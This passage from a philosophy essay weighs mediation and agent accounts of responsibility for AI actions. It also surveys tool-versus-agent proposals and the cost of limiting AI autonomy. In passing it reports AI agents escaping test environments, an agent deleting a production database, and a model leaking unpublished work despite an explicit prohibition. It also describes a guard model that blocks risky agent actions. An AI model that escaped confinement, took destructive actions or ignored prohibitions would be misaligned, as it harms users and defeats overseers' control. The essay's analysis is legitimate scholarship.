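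Verbeek's answer doesn't help the harness reply. He points out that nobody developed ultrasound to change abortion practices, and uses this to show that technologies matter morally in ways their makers didn't intend. If makers' intentions can't fully explain the effects of an ultrasound scanner, they are even less likely to explain an agent's choice among thousands of permitted actions. Redaelli's idea of preter-intentionality, that AI systems incorporate human intentions and exceed them, leads to the same conclusion.

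The reply is weaker still when a harness fails to confine the system. Reuters reported in December 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and reached other systems. The people who built a faulty barrier may be to blame for such an escape, but the fault explains only why the escape was possible, not what the system did once nobody's permissions limited it.

### Dividing the work

The two accounts might instead serve different purposes, the agent account for predicting what a system will do and the mediation account for determining who is responsible for it. The Replit database deletion seems to fit this division, since a tendency of the model best explained the deletion, while people were responsible for the missing barrier.

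But the jobs are connected, because whether a company was careless depends partly on what tests of the model's dispositions showed or would have shown. If Model Y's maker knew that the model leaked on 28 days out of 100 under an explicit prohibition, that rate is evidence against the maker. An account of responsibility that ignored dispositions would leave out this evidence.

The mediation account also makes predictions, such as the effect of the dial in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments. Limiting the account to questions of responsibility would discard some of its best evidence.

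The mediation account can also lead us to assign responsibility unfairly. In C with model Y, a leak would have been almost as likely even if the leader had explicitly forbidden any mention of unpublished work. If we start from her action, she looks like the natural person to blame, which would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone. But her action led to the leak only in the sense that she used the assistant. Whether that was careless depends on what she knew about the model, not on how it shaped her action.

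A better division would depend on the case. When a person's reasons would have changed the outcome, a mediation account can explain that outcome and help predict the next one. Otherwise, the explanation has to come from the system's dispositions, and responsibility from duties that people had before the system acted, such as testing it or limiting its access.

This division doesn't require us to call the system a moral agent. Another contributor to the symposium, Ibo van de Poel, observes that we can morally judge laws and social structures, which influence what people do, without treating them as moral agents. We can judge a model's dispositions in the same way. Unlike most laws, a model can respond differently to the same situation each time, so we have to judge it by how often it responds in a particular way.

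### Keeping AI a tool

If mediation accounts fail when AI systems act alone, we could restrict the systems' autonomy so that they rarely act alone. People proposed such restrictions long before AI agents became common.

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to explain the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought that researchers worried about dangerous AI had neglected the possibility of building very capable tools. In the mailbox example, an assistant built as a tool would show the leader the best reply, explain its likely effects and leave her to send it.

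Settings A and B show that leaving the last step to a person isn't enough. A driver can see at a glance that a route goes through the wrong town, but the leader missed a sentence in a draft and never saw the one behind the summary. The 3-SAT algorithm is a harder case. A proof changes nothing until somebody uses it, and people can ignore it, so a system that only delivered proofs would count as a tool by Karnofsky's definition. Yet no human reasons shaped the algorithm, and people understood only parts of it. Forbidding a system to act lets people decide what to do with its output, but it doesn't make the output easier to explain.

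Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents anyway. A system that has to wait for human approval is slower, so firms that remove the human will have an advantage. Agents should also think better, because they can choose which data to gather, which calculations to run and when to stop. The work on the zeta function fits this argument, since Claude used the subagents' own checks to decide which ideas to pursue, and having a person approve all 2,400 commands would have made the work much slower. But the competitive pressure Branwen describes is only a reason to expect voluntary restrictions to fail. It doesn't show that a law or a university's purchasing rule must fail too.

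In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that AI could become extremely capable as a collection of services rather than as a single tool or a single agent. Each service would have a bounded task and limited resources, and some could develop new services. For the mailbox, one service might sort messages, another draft replies and a third look for confidential material. An investigator could check each one separately. But limiting each service does not necessarily limit what they do together. Each of the 60 subagents had a limited job, but together they carried on a search that no person was directing.

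Yoshua Bengio and colleagues returned to non-agentic AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions with explicit probabilities, but would pursue no goals of its own. They suggest it could also check an agent's proposed actions, estimating the probability that each will cause harm and blocking it if that probability is too high.

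Such a guard could make human reasons count again in C, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. A university that cared more about confidentiality could set a lower risk limit. The guard would still have no access to anything the collaborator said in an unrecorded conversation, and it would have to judge plans at least as well as the agent makes them. Bengio and colleagues' proposal also keeps agents in use, so it restricts what they do more than whether they act alone.

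*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts weaker pressure towards autonomy than Branwen does. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they distinguish progress in AI methods from adoption, which they expect to take decades. In their view, poorly controlled systems will make too many errors to be worth using, so businesses have their own reasons to keep people involved. They also argue that safety isn't a property of a model alone. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so much of the protection has to come from outside the model. This is very close to the advice that follows from a mediation account.

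### What restriction would cost

Restricting agents is easiest to justify when they do poor work, because users then lose little by doing without them. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

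This affects the incentive to delegate. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, checking an agent's version takes one hour, and the person starts from scratch whenever the agent's version isn't good enough. At a success rate of 2.5%, delegation takes 1 + 0.975 × 10 = 10.75 hours on average, longer than doing the work without the agent. At 41.3%, it takes 1 + 0.587 × 10 = 6.87 hours on average, saving almost a third of the time. Delegation saves time once the success rate passes 10%.

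The rise therefore weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that errors will keep businesses from relying on autonomous systems. It doesn't refute their claim about slow adoption, because the index measures what agents can do, not how many firms use them. The best agent still falls short on nearly six projects in ten, which gives clients a strong reason to check the work.

The result supports Branwen only in part, because the index compares agents working alone with human professionals, not with professionals who use AI as a tool. The loss from restricting autonomy would be small if a professional with a good tool could finish the same project in two hours, but large if that person still needed nine. An experiment could give the same projects to agents working alone and to professionals using AI, and record the time, the quality and how well the person involved could explain the finished work.

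Finished freelance work also differs from a sent email. A client can reject a bad design before anyone uses it, but an email that leaks a result can't be taken back, and the person it harms never agreed to the delegation. A restriction could therefore apply to particular actions instead of to autonomy as a whole. Under the leader's agenda, for example, replies to journalists about current work wait for her. A model looking for a proof wouldn't need to pause like this during its search, because people can have the proof checked before they rely on it.
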